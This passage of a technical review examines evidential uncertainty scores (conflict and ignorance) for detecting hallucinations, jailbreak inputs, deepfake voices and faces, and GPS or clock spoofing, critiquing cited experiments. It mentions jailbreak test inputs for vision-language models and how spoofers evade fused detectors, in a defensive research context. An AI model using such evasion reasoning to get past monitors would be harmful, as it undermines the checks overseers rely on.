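The ignorance score IG is less standard. It is a sum over tokens, so its maximum is $J$ instead of 1, and it uses only the negative evidence. Suppose one token in a vocabulary of 1,000 has a weight of 5 in its favour, and each of the other 999 has a weight of 0.005 against it. The positive evidence gives the favoured token a mass of 0.993, so very little ignorance remains in the usual sense. But IG is about 995, compared with 1,000 when there is no evidence.

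There is a further problem with the offsets that Huang and colleagues compute from each answer. If $a_{ij}$ is the centred coefficient that links feature $z_i$ to token $j$, and $\bar a$ is an average of such coefficients, their published solution for the offset gives the weight of evidence

$$w_{ij}=a_{ij}z_i-(a_{ij}-\bar a)\,z_i=\bar a\,z_i$$

The individual coefficient cancels out, so the weight no longer depends on how strongly the feature supports the token. In the derivation, the offset uses the average of each feature over all the tokens of the answer, so the cancellation is complete only for one-token answers. But many of the test questions call for just "yes" or "no". For a one-token answer, an exact application of the least commitment principle would give every feature an equal share of the token's score. All the evidence about a token would then have the same sign and the conflict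 would be zero, so the principle can't justify a non-zero conflict on such an answer. CF and IG may still be useful scores, but their names are weak evidence that they measure conflict and ignorance.

### Which wrong answers each score finds

Huang and colleagues tested the scores in four settings. In the hallucination setting, the models may report objects or relationships that are not in the image. The jailbreak setting mostly consists of images with a false label written across them and attempts to elicit harmful answers. The adversarial images contain small computed changes. The out-of-distribution (OOD) images are blurred, noisy or pixelated, or imitate a style such as Van Gogh's. The table gives the AUROCs, averaged over the four models.

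| Setting | Conflict | Ignorance | Best of five baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.742 |
| Jailbreak | 0.757 | 0.665 | 0.752 |
| Adversarial | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.717 |
| OOD | 0.894 | 0.948 | 0.694 |

Entropy is the best baseline for hallucinations and adversarial images. HiddenDetect, which searches a model's internal states for signs of refusal, is the best baseline for the other two settings. Huang and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come from conflict and out-of-distribution failures from ignorance.

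The AUROCs compare the model's wrong answers (the positive cases) with its right answers in the same setting, not OOD images with ordinary ones. A value of 0.948 means that ignorance was usually higher on the altered images the model got wrong than on those it got right. This is close to what a bank wants from a deferral score, but it doesn't show that ignorance rises because an image is unfamiliar.

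A more serious problem is that the right answer to every question is "yes". In the OOD setting, each prompt asks whether the true caption matches the picture, and in the adversarial setting, each prompt asks whether the image shows the true label. Almost every wrong answer is therefore a "no", and a score that only reflected which word the model had chosen could reach an AUROC of 1 without measuring uncertainty. Conflict and ignorance could also benefit from this, because both are computed from the features that determine the word. Entropy does not, because an equally confident "yes" and "no" have the same entropy.

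This could explain why ignorance reached 0.999 on OOD images for two of the four models. The images with false labels, which make up 1,800 of the 2,800 jailbreak inputs, have a similar flaw, since the right answer is always option (a). An easy control is to pair half the OOD images with a wrong caption, so that "no" is right as often as "yes". Some of the "no" answers may be correct, because Huang and colleagues made the OOD images from the captions with an image generator, whose output doesn't always match the prompt.

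### How stable the contrast is

Even if we accept these AUROCs, conflict also does well on OOD images, beating every baseline on average. Ignorance has an average AUROC 0.054 higher than conflict, but nearly all of this gap comes from one model, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, where ignorance scores 0.999 and conflict scores 0.809. For the other three models, the gaps are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.020.

The link between hallucination and conflict also depends on the type of hallucination. On questions about objects, conflict was clearly the better score for two models and ignorance for one, while both had an AUROC of 0.999 for the fourth. On questions about relationships between objects, ignorance was at least slightly better for all four models. For InternVL2.5-8B, ignorance had an AUROC of 0.840 and conflict only 0.593.

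Which score was better also varied with model size. In the Qwen family, averaged over the settings, ignorance was better in the 3-billion-parameter model and conflict in the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. In the largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, conflict was slightly better than ignorance on OOD images (0.731 against 0.714), and an entropy baseline reached 0.717. Huang and colleagues call this model's results largely consistent with those for the smaller ones, but the order of conflict and ignorance on OOD images is reversed.

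They tested whether the two scores detect different hallucinations on the same 72-billion-parameter model. Flagging an answer when either score was above its threshold caught 92.4 per cent of hallucinations, compared with 90.6 per cent for ignorance alone and 88.5 per cent for conflict alone. Precision was about 92 per cent in all three cases, though slightly higher for conflict alone. Each score therefore catches some hallucinations that the other misses, but the gain from using both is small.

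The best evidence for premise 4 is a small experiment in the appendix. It uses LeNet, a simple image classifier, trained on handwritten digits or on German traffic signs. The OOD images show clothing, so they really are unfamiliar, and there are no yes-or-no questions. The attacker creates each adversarial image by making a single computed change to an existing image.

| Test | Conflict | Ignorance | Ensemble of five | Sensoy's network |
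|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, clothing as OOD | 0.972 | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.802 |
| Signs, clothing as OOD | 0.944 | 0.995 | 0.969 | 0.802 |
| Digits, adversarial | 0.935 | 0.701 | 0.933 | 0.892 |
| Signs, adversarial | 0.962 | 0.894 | 0.980 | 0.912 |

With both training sets, ignorance is better at detecting clothing and conflict is better at detecting adversarial images. The gap is large for perturbed digits, where conflict is ahead by 0.234. But conflict also rises on clothing, so the bank could not identify the fault from high conflict alone. It would have to look for calls where conflict is high and ignorance is not. A direct test would measure how well the difference between the two scores separates clothing from perturbed images. The comparison also omits softmax confidence and the energy score, and the attacker did not take either evidential score into account.

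The scores can also be computed at earlier layers. As information passes through the large models, ignorance tends to fall and conflict tends to rise. The distributions of the two scores can separate the four settings more clearly than entropy does, with adversarial images standing out most, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this works only in certain layers. A bank would therefore have to choose the layer using faults it had already seen.

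### Three heads that share an encoder

Sulc's network obtains conflict differently. An encoder turns each input into features, and three small output layers, called heads, each produce a mass function from those features. The heads convert evidence into masses using the same formula as Sensoy's network. Yager's rule then combines the three mass functions and assigns any conflict between them to Θ.

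Sulc has a practical argument for choosing this rule over Dempster's. Training adjusts a network by its gradients, which measure how much a small change in one quantity alters another. Under Dempster's rule, the combined mass is $q(A)/(1-\kappa)$, where $q(A)$ is the product mass that falls on $A$. If $x$ is one of the masses going into the rule, the quotient rule of calculus gives

$$\frac{\partial m(A)}{\partial x}=\frac{1}{1-\kappa}\,\frac{\partial q(A)}{\partial x}+\frac{q(A)}{(1-\kappa)^2}\,\frac{\partial\kappa}{\partial x}$$

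This can grow without limit as κ approaches 1. When Sulc checked two heads that give equal masses to different classes, the largest derivative was 1.33 at a κ of 0.25 and about 5,000 at a κ of 0.9998. With Yager's rule, it was 1 at every level of conflict, and Sulc proves that it can never be larger. Despite the squared term, the derivative under Dempster's rule grows only like $1/(1-\kappa)$, consistent with these figures, because $q(A)$ can't exceed $1-\kappa$.

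The argument is sound, but the heads' outputs in these experiments seldom conflicted enough for it to matter. Mean conflict on the test images was 0.022 for CIFAR-10 and 0.144 for CIFAR-100, which makes $1/(1-\kappa)$ about 1.02 and 1.17. The network trained successfully with Dempster's rule and reached 94.3 per cent accuracy, the same as with Yager's rule. Sulc had to stop $1-\kappa$ from falling below $10^{-8}$ and argues that Dempster's good results depend on this safeguard, but a limit that low would rarely apply. The gradients would matter more for the bank's two detectors, whose κ of 0.64 makes the factor 2.8.

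### Ignorance mass and human disagreement

Sulc then compared $m(\Theta)$ with how much people disagreed about the same inputs. CIFAR-10H contains the labels that about 50 people gave to each of 10,000 small photographs. ChaosNLI contains 100 people's judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The networks were trained on single labels, so their training data did not include the disagreement.

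The rank correlation between $m(\Theta)$ and disagreement was 0.278 on the photographs and 0.346 on 1,514 sentence pairs. On the sentence pairs, the correlation with disagreement was also 0.346 for the energy score and 0.390 for softmax entropy. A bank that wanted to predict which recordings its staff would disagree about would therefore do at least as well with entropy, although all these correlations come from a single training run.

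The correlation on the photographs was 0.263 with Dempster's rule, which is not clearly different from the 0.278 with Yager's. The rules differed mainly in the size of $m(\Theta)$, which averaged 0.044 with Yager's rule and 0.005 with Dempster's on the tenth of photographs that people disagreed about most. If the heads behaved alike in the two networks, roughly nine-tenths of the 0.044 under Yager's rule came from conflict.

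Sulc interprets this as ignorance mass showing where people don't know the answer. The result fits poorly with premise 4, because a familiar photograph that could be a cat or a dog should raise conflict, not ignorance. Yager's $m(\Theta)$ rises on both such photographs and unfamiliar inputs.

The remedy is again to report the two parts of Yager's sum separately. The suspicious minute of speech has 0.04 ignorance and 0.64 conflict, for a total of 0.68, while the static has 0.81 ignorance and 0.01 conflict, for a total of 0.82. But the correlations and OOD results all use the total, so they can't show whether ignorance and conflict respond to different inputs.

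*EvidentialRAG* (2026) points out a related risk of counting the same disagreement twice. Its method, for language models that answer from several retrieved documents, moves an adjustable share of the conflict between documents to Θ. It therefore uses the average conflict between pairs of documents only as a diagnostic and does not add it to $m(\Theta)$. If the bank added κ to Yager's $m(\Theta)$ for the suspicious speech, it would get 1.32, which exceeds the total belief of 1.

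### The same network on OOD images

Sulc also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each score ranked images from seven OOD sets above familiar ones. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs and its standard deviation.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.954 ± 0.002 |
| $m(\Theta)$, Dempster's rule | 0.912 ± 0.012 |
| Sensoy's evidential network | 0.895 ± 0.031 |
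| Energy | 0.863 ± 0.056 |
| $m(\Theta)$, Yager's rule | 0.860 ± 0.055 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.653 ± 0.033 |

Every evidential score beats softmax confidence by more than 0.2, but the softmax score of 0.653 seems to be a weak baseline. Sulc computed both softmax confidence and energy from the logits of the Yager network, which had not learned to produce softmax probabilities. Suppose such a network has ten classes and finds evidence of 60 for one, 40 for another and almost none for the rest. The masses on the two classes are about 0.55 and 0.36, so the verdict is rather uncertain. Large logits are almost equal to the evidence in this design, so softmax would compare 60 with 40 and give a confidence of more than 0.99999999. In Hofman's comparison, an ordinary softmax network trained on the same photographs scored about 0.9, although the OOD sets were different.

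The energy score from the same logits does as well as Yager's $m(\Theta)$, so adding conflict to ignorance gave no visible advantage. Dempster's rule, which removes the conflict, has a higher average than Yager's, but the Yager results vary so much between runs that this difference is uncertain, while the ensemble's lead is much clearer.

The network has a mechanism that should discount unreliable heads by moving their mass to Θ. In the most direct test of a broken source in these experiments, Sulc used random noise to corrupt the features that one head received, much as a failing microphone would. The mechanism rated the damaged head lowest in all three runs, but still gave it a reliability of at least 0.9999, so it moved almost nothing to Θ. Sulc attributes this to the shared encoder and suggests a test with independent sources. For the bank, this would mean detectors with separate networks,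 and preferably separate microphones or other sensors.

The order in which Yager's rule combined the three heads made little difference on CIFAR-10. Changing the order can give three different results, but their masses differed by only 0.002 in total and no image changed class. Order may matter more for sources that disagree more often.

### Maps of missing and conflicting evidence

A human reviewer may want to know which part of an input caused the doubt. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) produce two heat maps for each image, one for vacuity and one for dissonance. Each map combines an evidential network's beliefs about the whole image with a separate method's estimates of how much each pixel contributed to each class.

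One photograph of a cat got a belief of 0.35 for "cat" and 0.37 for "dog", with a dissonance of 0.70 and a vacuity of 0.28. The dissonance map highlighted the face and upper body, where the two animals look alike, as a conflict alarm should.

Another photograph showed a parachutist and the Statue of Liberty, and the network had no class for statues. It gave 0.47 to "parachute" and 0.33 to "church", apparently because the statue resembles a church tower. Dissonance was 0.65 and vacuity only 0.21. The image was only partly unfamiliar, because the parachute was a known class. Two objects supporting two labels is also a reasonable case of conflict. But nothing in these scores indicated that "church" was wrong. In the bank, an unfamiliar noise behind a customer's voice could likewise sound like a synthesiser, and the call would then go to the fraud specialist.

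A third example, a brain scan from an Alzheimer's disease data set, has a reported vacuity of 0.37 and a reported dissonance of 0.71. These add up to more than 1, which is impossible under the definitions. The reported beliefs of 0.49 and 0.36 imply a vacuity of 0.15, so at least one figure must be wrong.

The formula gives a vacuity of 1 to any pixel that contributed to no class, even when the network is certain about the image as a whole. A patch of empty sky behind a clearly visible aeroplane could therefore be bright on the map of missing evidence. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their method spreads beliefs about the whole image over its parts, and that examining each part separately could give different beliefs.

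They also rotated a handwritten 9 from 0 to 180 degrees. Vacuity stayed high throughout, while dissonance peaked during the first 20 degrees and again later, as the shape began to resemble other digits. This fits the expected pattern, but the network had been trained to treat randomly rotated images as maximally uncertain, so rotation was not a new fault for it. Their pixel-deletion tests also provide little evidence about dissonance, because only five of the digit images they examined had any.

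### Whether one network can give two separate measures

Experiments on a similar problem, separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, show how easily two measures from one network can end up giving the same information, though this pair is not the same as conflict and ignorance. For an ensemble, a common formula splits the entropy of the average prediction into two parts. The average entropy of the members' predictions counts as aleatoric, and the remainder, which reflects disagreement between members, counts as epistemic.

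*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied this formula to twelve methods, including two evidential ones. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. Some correlation is natural because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

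Shen's theorem suggests why the two parts of an evidential network's uncertainty could be correlated. If the total $S$ is the same for every familiar input, both parts depend only on the class probabilities, and with two labels both rise as confidence falls. Vacuity and dissonance could become correlated for a different reason. A high value of either one limits the other, but both are close to zero on confident inputs, which make up most of an ordinary test set.

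A much lower correlation of 0.15 came from combining two unrelated scores, the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax classifier and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance was the best at detecting corrupted images and had no correlation with human disagreement about labels. However, its designers' method uses sample OOD images for tuning, and here these were corrupted as severely as the test images. Its advantage disappeared on more severe corruption. The result still suggests that the bank might separate the two faults better with a distance score and a softmax classifier than by dividing the output of one evidential network.

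A newer benchmark suggests that some correlation between estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is to be expected. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs from 13 real data sets and generated the answers from known random functions with known noise. They could then calculate the true uncertainties and compare them with the estimates of 17 methods. When they measured epistemic uncertainty by the spread of functions compatible with the data, the two true uncertainties had an average correlation of 0.42. The correlation was lower for the estimates of an ensemble of neural networks (0.36) and higher for those of an evidential network (0.57).

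But a low correlation did not guarantee accurate estimates, and the evidential network was one of the two worst methods at matching the true uncertainties. These tasks involve predicting numbers, not classes, so the ranking may not apply to a monitor that labels calls.

Wizgall and colleagues also trained methods on white wines and tested them on red ones. The evidential network's epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.482, slightly worse than chance, whereas a simple distance from the training data reached 0.982. When they selected red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, the ranking of methods changed, and ensembles did best, with an AUROC of at most 0.666. A score that detects one kind of unfamiliar input can therefore miss another.

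Part of the confusion between measures may come from errors that a method doesn't account for. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that when a model is systematically wrong, common methods attribute some of the error to noise in the data, so they overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. In image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that the measure that works best for a task is often not the theoretically recommended one, and that the best choice can depend strongly on the data and the model.

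Training the two uncertainty outputs separately can make them less correlated. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes networks with two such outputs, each with its own trainable parameters and training target. One learns to predict the network's errors, and the other learns how ambiguous the labels are. On five data sets, this greatly reduced the correlation without harming accuracy, and each output tracked the quantity it was meant to. The bank could do something similar if several employees labelled the same recordings, which would give the network examples of real disagreement to learn from. The training targets would then produce the separation without the need for Dempster-Shafer theory.

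How much the bank should spend on this depends on what it does with a deferred call. Paplhám (2026) proves in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best score for deciding which cases to leave undecided is a weighted average of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties. A single well-chosen number may therefore be enough if staff can only answer "genuine" or "spoofed". If they can do more, the bank could test the separate numbers by muffling some genuine recordings, mixing synthetic speech into others, and checking how often the larger number corresponds to the change made.

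## Spoofed inputs that imitate a genuine source

A good spoof gives a monitor plenty of evidence for the wrong label, whereas a muffled recording gives it too little evidence. If a cloned voice has the same features as the customer's own voice, the monitor assigns it the same masses, with high belief in "genuine", little ignorance and no conflict. No formula applied to the network's output can then reveal the fraud.

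Ignorance and conflict can still help in two situations. The clone may have flaws of a kind absent from the training data, which could raise the ignorance mass. Or the bank may have a second source of evidence that the fraudster did not also fake, which would raise the conflict.

### Voices from unfamiliar synthesisers

In *FADEL*, Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) turned two existing synthetic-speech detectors into evidential networks. They used ASVspoof 2019, a public collection of genuine and spoofed recordings. Its training part contains six spoofing algorithms, and its test part contains 13, labelled A07 to A19. Eleven of these use new methods, while A16 and A19 use the same methods as two of the training algorithms. For AASIST, the better detector, the average equal error rate over three runs fell from 1.47 to 1.21 per cent. On ASVspoof 2021, whose recordings have passed through telephone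 systems, it fell from 8.08 to 5.60 per cent.

The second result is more relevant to a bank that speaks to its customers by telephone. But ASAM, a training method that helps networks cope with unfamiliar data, brought the same detector down to 6.10 per cent without evidential outputs, so about four-fifths of the improvement was achievable without them.

Kang, Yoon and colleagues scored recordings by the mean probability of "genuine", not by vacuity. They attribute the improvement to less extreme probabilities. The softmax detector's outputs clustered near 0 and 1, while the evidential detector's were more spread out. But the equal error rate, like the AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores, so spreading them out can't change it by itself. The new training must also have changed which recordings scored as more genuine than others. This is a real benefit for classifying recordings as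 genuine or spoofed, but not for deciding when to defer to a human.

They did average vacuity for each spoofing algorithm. The average rose with the algorithm's equal error rate, except for A07, A16 and A17. *Trusted Fake Audio Detection Based on Dirichlet Distribution* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard these three are to detect. It reports the equal error rate for each algorithm using its own, very similar evidential version of AASIST. The table also includes A18, the hardest of the 13 to detect.

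| Algorithm | Softmax AASIST (%) | Evidential AASIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A07 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| A16 | 1.36 | 1.03 |
| A17 | 2.52 | 1.97 |
| A18 | 4.53 | 4.17 |

Attack A07 is easy to detect, so a misleading vacuity there would do little harm. A17 is one of the hardest attacks to detect. Over telephone lines, its equal error rate was 12.51 per cent with softmax and 9.30 per cent with the evidential version. If vacuity is too low on A17, it fails where the bank most needs a reason to defer to a human.

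An average over an algorithm also doesn't show whether vacuity is higher on the recordings the detector gets wrong, which a deferral rule needs. Vacuity could be equally high on all A18 recordings, including those the detector correctly rejects. Kang, Yoon and colleagues did not test deferral or conflict.

Ding and colleagues come closer to testing deferral. They suggest sending uncertain recordings to human experts or a more advanced model, and they sorted the test recordings into ten equal groups by vacuity. Accuracy was generally above 95 per cent where vacuity was low and fell considerably as vacuity rose. Softmax confidence might well show the same pattern, but they did not check. They also report much better calibration, with the average gap between AASIST's confidence and its accuracy falling from 0.150 to 0.016. However, for the ordinary detector they used the raw score, rescaled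 to run from 0 to 1, as the confidence, which is a weaker baseline than softmax probability.

Ding and colleagues' error rates suggest that the benefit depends on details of the training. On the telephone recordings, the error rate of their version of AASIST fell only from 8.16 to 7.65 per cent, a far smaller improvement than in *FADEL*. Both teams used the same network and basic loss, but Ding and colleagues added Sensoy's penalty on evidence for the wrong label.

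The two teams also disagree about what vacuity means, although they compute it in the same way. *FADEL* treats it as epistemic uncertainty, while Ding and colleagues describe it as aleatoric. A bank would respond to epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples of new synthesisers, and to aleatoric uncertainty by asking the caller to find a better line. Neither experiment shows which response is right when vacuity is high.

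### Faces as images and as frequencies

*Open Set Face Forgery Detection via Dual-Level Evidence Collection* (Cai, Gernon and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with two branches. One examines the image itself. The other examines its frequency map, which shows how much fine and coarse pattern the image contains and can reveal traces that forgery software leaves. Each branch divides its belief among "real", several known types of fake, and Θ, and Dempster's rule combines the two branches' beliefs. If the remaining uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system labels the face as a new type of fake. Each class has its own threshold, set so that 95 per cent of its training images count as known.

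The experimenters left some types of fake out of the training data and measured what percentage of them the system recognised as new.

| New type of fake | Image branch | Frequency branch | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped faces | 13.0 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Reenacted expressions | 30.9 | 8.5 | 36.2 |
| Entirely synthetic faces | 8.3 | 7.7 | 32.6 |
| Edited or multiply altered faces | 50.6 | 90.4 | 79.7 |
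| Average | 25.7 | 30.2 | 45.2 |

A small change to the uncertainty formula raised the average to 46.35 per cent, compared with 26.17 per cent for the best competing method. The system still missed more than half of the new fakes, but a miss is not always dangerous, because a bank would also refuse a face labelled as a known type of fake. When the system only had to separate real faces from fake ones, its accuracy was 85.4 per cent, compared with 79.1 per cent for the best competitor. All these figures come from a single run.

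In the fourth row, adding the image branch made the frequency branch worse. Dempster's rule offers a possible explanation. A source's mass on Θ can't contradict anything, so the product mass that survives the removal of conflict, $1-\kappa$, is at least as large as either source's ignorance mass. If these masses are $u_1$ and $u_2$, it follows that

$$u=\frac{u_1u_2}{1-\kappa}\le\min(u_1,u_2)$$

The combined ignorance cannot exceed that of the less ignorant source. If the image branch confidently labels an edited face as real, the combined ignorance will be low even if the frequency branch's is high.

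Conflict can still raise the combined ignorance a little through the division by $1-\kappa$. Suppose each branch assigns 0.7 to one class and 0.3 to Θ. The combined ignorance is 0.09 if the branches favour the same class and 0.18 if they favour different ones. Some of the benefit of combining the branches may therefore come from their disagreements, but Cai and colleagues do not report κ, so the size of this effect is unknown.

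### A deceived sensor and an independent check

Both branches examine the same picture, so one forgery may deceive both. A source that the attacker has not interfered with is more useful. Suppose a ship's satellite receiver picks up a counterfeit signal and assigns 0.9 to "genuine" and 0.1 to Θ. The ship's radar shows a coastline where, according to the reported position, there should be open water. The radar check assigns 0.7 to "spoofed" and 0.3 to Θ. The conflict κ is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the three combination rules give the following masses.

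| Rule | Genuine | Spoofed | Θ | ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Yager | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Smets | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

An officer who sees only the output of Dempster's rule gets a fairly firm "genuine". The ignorance mass even fell from 0.10 to 0.08 when the radar contradicted the receiver. The pessimistic decision rule would also accept the signal, because accepting has an upper loss of 0.27, below the loss of 0.3 for deferring.

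Yager's rule puts a mass of 0.66 on Θ, so a threshold of 0.5 would refer the case to the officer. But an officer who reads that mass as missing evidence might wait for a stronger signal, even though the counterfeit is already strong. The monitor should therefore keep κ separate, as it should for the suspicious minute of speech, and also show what each source indicated before the combination.

Dempster's rule also favours the more certain source, which is a poor policy when an attacker is trying to make one source certain. The ship's designers could discount the receiver because a radio signal is easier to fake than a coastline. With a reliability of 0.5, the receiver's masses become 0.45 on "genuine" and 0.55 on Θ. Dempster's rule then gives 0.20 to "genuine", 0.56 to "spoofed" and 0.24 to Θ, so the result now favours "spoofed" instead of "genuine". The designers would have to base that reliability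 on knowledge of likely attacks, because they could not infer it from a perfect fake.

### Two detectors in a satellite receiver

*Response Characteristics of Key Filtering Parameters and Applicability of Interference Detection* attributes a 2025 tanker collision in the Gulf of Oman to spoofing. It also describes spoofing in the Persian Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 that shifted the apparent tracks of over a thousand commercial vessels.

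In *A Method of Detections' Fusion for GNSS Anti-Spoofing*, Tao, Li and Lu (2016) applied Dempster's rule to two detectors inside a GPS receiver. The first checks whether the strength of the match between the incoming signal and the satellite's code stays steady. The second compares the Doppler shifts of the carrier wave and the code it carries. Relative motion between satellite and receiver produces these shifts in a fixed ratio of 1,540 to 1, which a careless spoofer may get wrong.

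Each detector produces a test statistic $T$, which measures how abnormal the signal is, and has an alarm threshold γ. One of the formulas that Tao and colleagues use to obtain masses is

$$m(\text{genuine})=2^{-T/\gamma},\qquad m(\text{spoofed})=1-2^{-T/\gamma}$$

At the threshold each label gets 0.5. In practice they blend this with a second formula that falls more steeply.

Tao and colleagues tested the method on four attacks from TEXBAT, a public set of recorded GPS spoofing tests, using the signal of one satellite. Each detector had a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.005 and judged 50 milliseconds of signal at a time. On a clean recording, each detector raised a few false alarms, and fusion removed all of them. In the attack recordings, the fused result became abnormal when the counterfeit signal took effect. In one recording, it crossed the threshold even though the Doppler detector had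 raised no alarm. The paper presents these results as graphs over time and gives no detection rates for the recordings, so the experiment can't show how often the method would miss an attack.

The paper assigns no mass to Θ, so its monitor can't represent ignorance. It defines the conflict κ and calls a result unreliable when κ is high, but its decision rule ignores κ. In its example of conflicting evidence, one detector gives 0.8 to "genuine" and the other gives 0.3. κ is 0.62, but the fused output is still 0.632 for "genuine", so the attack would pass without an alarm, much as in the ship example.

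Without mass on ignorance, a low statistic from one detector can also cancel another detector's alarm. Suppose the spoofer gets the Doppler ratio nearly right, so that $T/\gamma$ is 0.2 for the Doppler detector. Under the formula above, that detector assigns 0.87 to "genuine", and the fused result indicates spoofing only if the other detector's statistic is almost three times its threshold. A correct Doppler ratio is weak evidence that a signal is genuine, because a competent spoofer reproduces it. Most of the Doppler detector's mass should therefore go to Θ, which would preserve the other detector's alarm. *Enhanced Position Verification for VANETs using Subjective Logic* (2017), which concerns false positions that vehicles send to each other, allows for this by having each detector output belief, disbelief and uncertainty before fusion.

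### When sources share a weakness

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs independent evidence and that some receiver measurements are related. Both of their detectors also depend on the same antenna, so a better spoofed signal can make both readings look more genuine. Passing results between sensors can also create dependence. *Credible fusion of evidence in distributed system subject to cyberattacks* (2024) notes that intermediate results can circulate through a network, so the same evidence is counted several times.

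Using different kinds of sensor helps but does not guarantee independence. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, but their errors build up over time. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Coupled Visual/Inertial/GNSS Navigation System* points out that this makes them worse at detecting a counterfeit that drifts slowly away from the true position. Navigation systems also often use satellite positions to update their estimate of the vehicle's position. *Detection-Aware Delayed Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV GNSS Spoofing Mitigation* warns that counterfeit measurements can enter this estimate before any check is complete, making the estimate follow the false track. A monitor that compares the satellite position with such an estimate would find little conflict, because the spoofer has moved both.

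The same work criticises the usual practice of testing detectors by adding artificial errors to recorded satellite data. In a real flight, a false position changes the steering, which changes the path and therefore the readings of every other sensor. The TEXBAT recordings contain actual spoofed signals, but they are also fixed and don't change in response to the receiver's output.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor vulnerabilities, describes cross-checking as a widely trusted defence that relies on some sensors being uncompromised. Attacking several sensors at once is hard, but a few studies have corrupted the combined result by attacking only the sensor that dominates it. *SoK* (2026), a survey on autonomous vehicles, concludes that current fusion algorithms can't handle attacks that create inconsistencies between sensors whose data is processed separately.

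Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Combination of Untrusted Time information Based on Optimized Dempster-Shafer Theory*, measured how shared corruption affects Dempster's rule. Their system synchronizes a local clock with a distant one over several paths, such as optical fibres. An attacker can falsify the time a path delivers by delaying its signal. The system judges each path "normal" or "attacked" by comparing its time with the local clock and with every other path. When a difference is large, the system assigns nearly all the mass to "attacked".

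In a simulation with five paths, the attacker delayed one path at a time by 10 nanoseconds. Plain Dempster's rule caught every attack, but its precision was 20 per cent because it flagged all five paths whenever one was under attack. Each honest path differed greatly from the delayed one, and that one comparison gave near-certain evidence of an attack, which outweighed all the other evidence, as in Zadeh's example. With the mass on "attacked" capped, the rule still caught every attack and raised no false alarms.

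The cap failed when the attacker delayed two paths by the same amount. The difference between those two was close to zero, so each supplied strong evidence that the other was normal, and the capped evidence from the unattacked paths could not always outweigh it. The system missed 10 of 40 attacks on two of the paths and 7 of 40 on two others. Limiting the mass on "normal" as well restored perfect detection, and the two limits together work much like the discounting applied to Zadeh's doctors.

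No such limit helps if the attacker delays every path equally. The paths then agree with each other and differ only from the local clock, just as they would if the local clock had jumped, so the system would adjust a local clock that was already right.

### Alarms from ordinary faults

Clock jumps are a common harmless fault, and using several sources clearly helps distinguish them from attacks. In an experiment with three fibre paths, Li, Luo and colleagues added a delay attack every 50 seconds and a one-nanosecond jump in the local clock every 30 seconds. Their method detected all the attacks and flagged none of the jumps as attacks, whereas a single-path detector misclassified jumps as attacks. Conflict between the paths distinguished the two because a jump shifts every path's reading together and the attack did not.

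A fault in one sensor is harder to distinguish from an attack. If a broken radar on the ship gave 0.7 to "spoofed" while the satellite signal was genuine, κ would again be 0.63 and every mass in the table would be the same. Experiments that leave out such faults don't test how a monitor handles them. *Explaining RADAR features for detecting spoofing attacks in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Rastogi, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2022) uses belief functions to decide whether an object ahead of a car is stationary or moving, but excludes sensor errors to keep the scenario simple. The method correctly classified all the spoofed packets, but there were only eleven. The ignorance mass was about 0.35 on six of them and practically zero on the other five, so it was not a dependable sign of spoofing even in this simplified test.

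Ordinary faults matter because they are usually more common than attacks. Suppose spoofing affects one hour in 1,000 and a threshold on κ catches 90 per cent of those hours, while ordinary faults push κ over the same threshold in 1 per cent of hours without spoofing. Only about one alarm in twelve would then be a real attack, and officers might start to ignore the alarms.

*High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) reduces such alarms for road vehicles in two ways. It divides the disagreement between satellite positions and the motion measured by other sensors by the amount normally expected, then raises an alarm only if the evidence persists. Waiting should filter out brief disturbances, but it gives a spoofer more time. A permanently failed sensor also disagrees persistently, so the ship's officer would still need a third source, such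 as a depth reading to compare with the chart, to find out which of the first two is wrong.

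## Adversarially perturbed inputs

A fraudster who plays a cloned voice has to hope that the monitor makes a mistake, but a more capable one can add a faint hiss computed to make a mistake more likely. The hiss may be designed to produce a wrong label, or to lower or raise the uncertainty score. Premise 5 has to hold in all these cases.

### A correct label or an alarm

In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) ask whether a network given a perturbed image should become uncertain and give no answer, or ignore the change and give the right label. They prefer the right label, because the change means nothing to a human. They also want the network to still distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones when someone has altered either kind.

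The bank has a practical reason not to defer every call with hiss, since a fraudster could then fill the staff's queue by adding hiss to ordinary calls. But no label is correct for a fire alarm, so the monitor should still defer when someone adds hiss to one. The right response depends on whether the original input was familiar, so experimenters need to specify which kind they altered.

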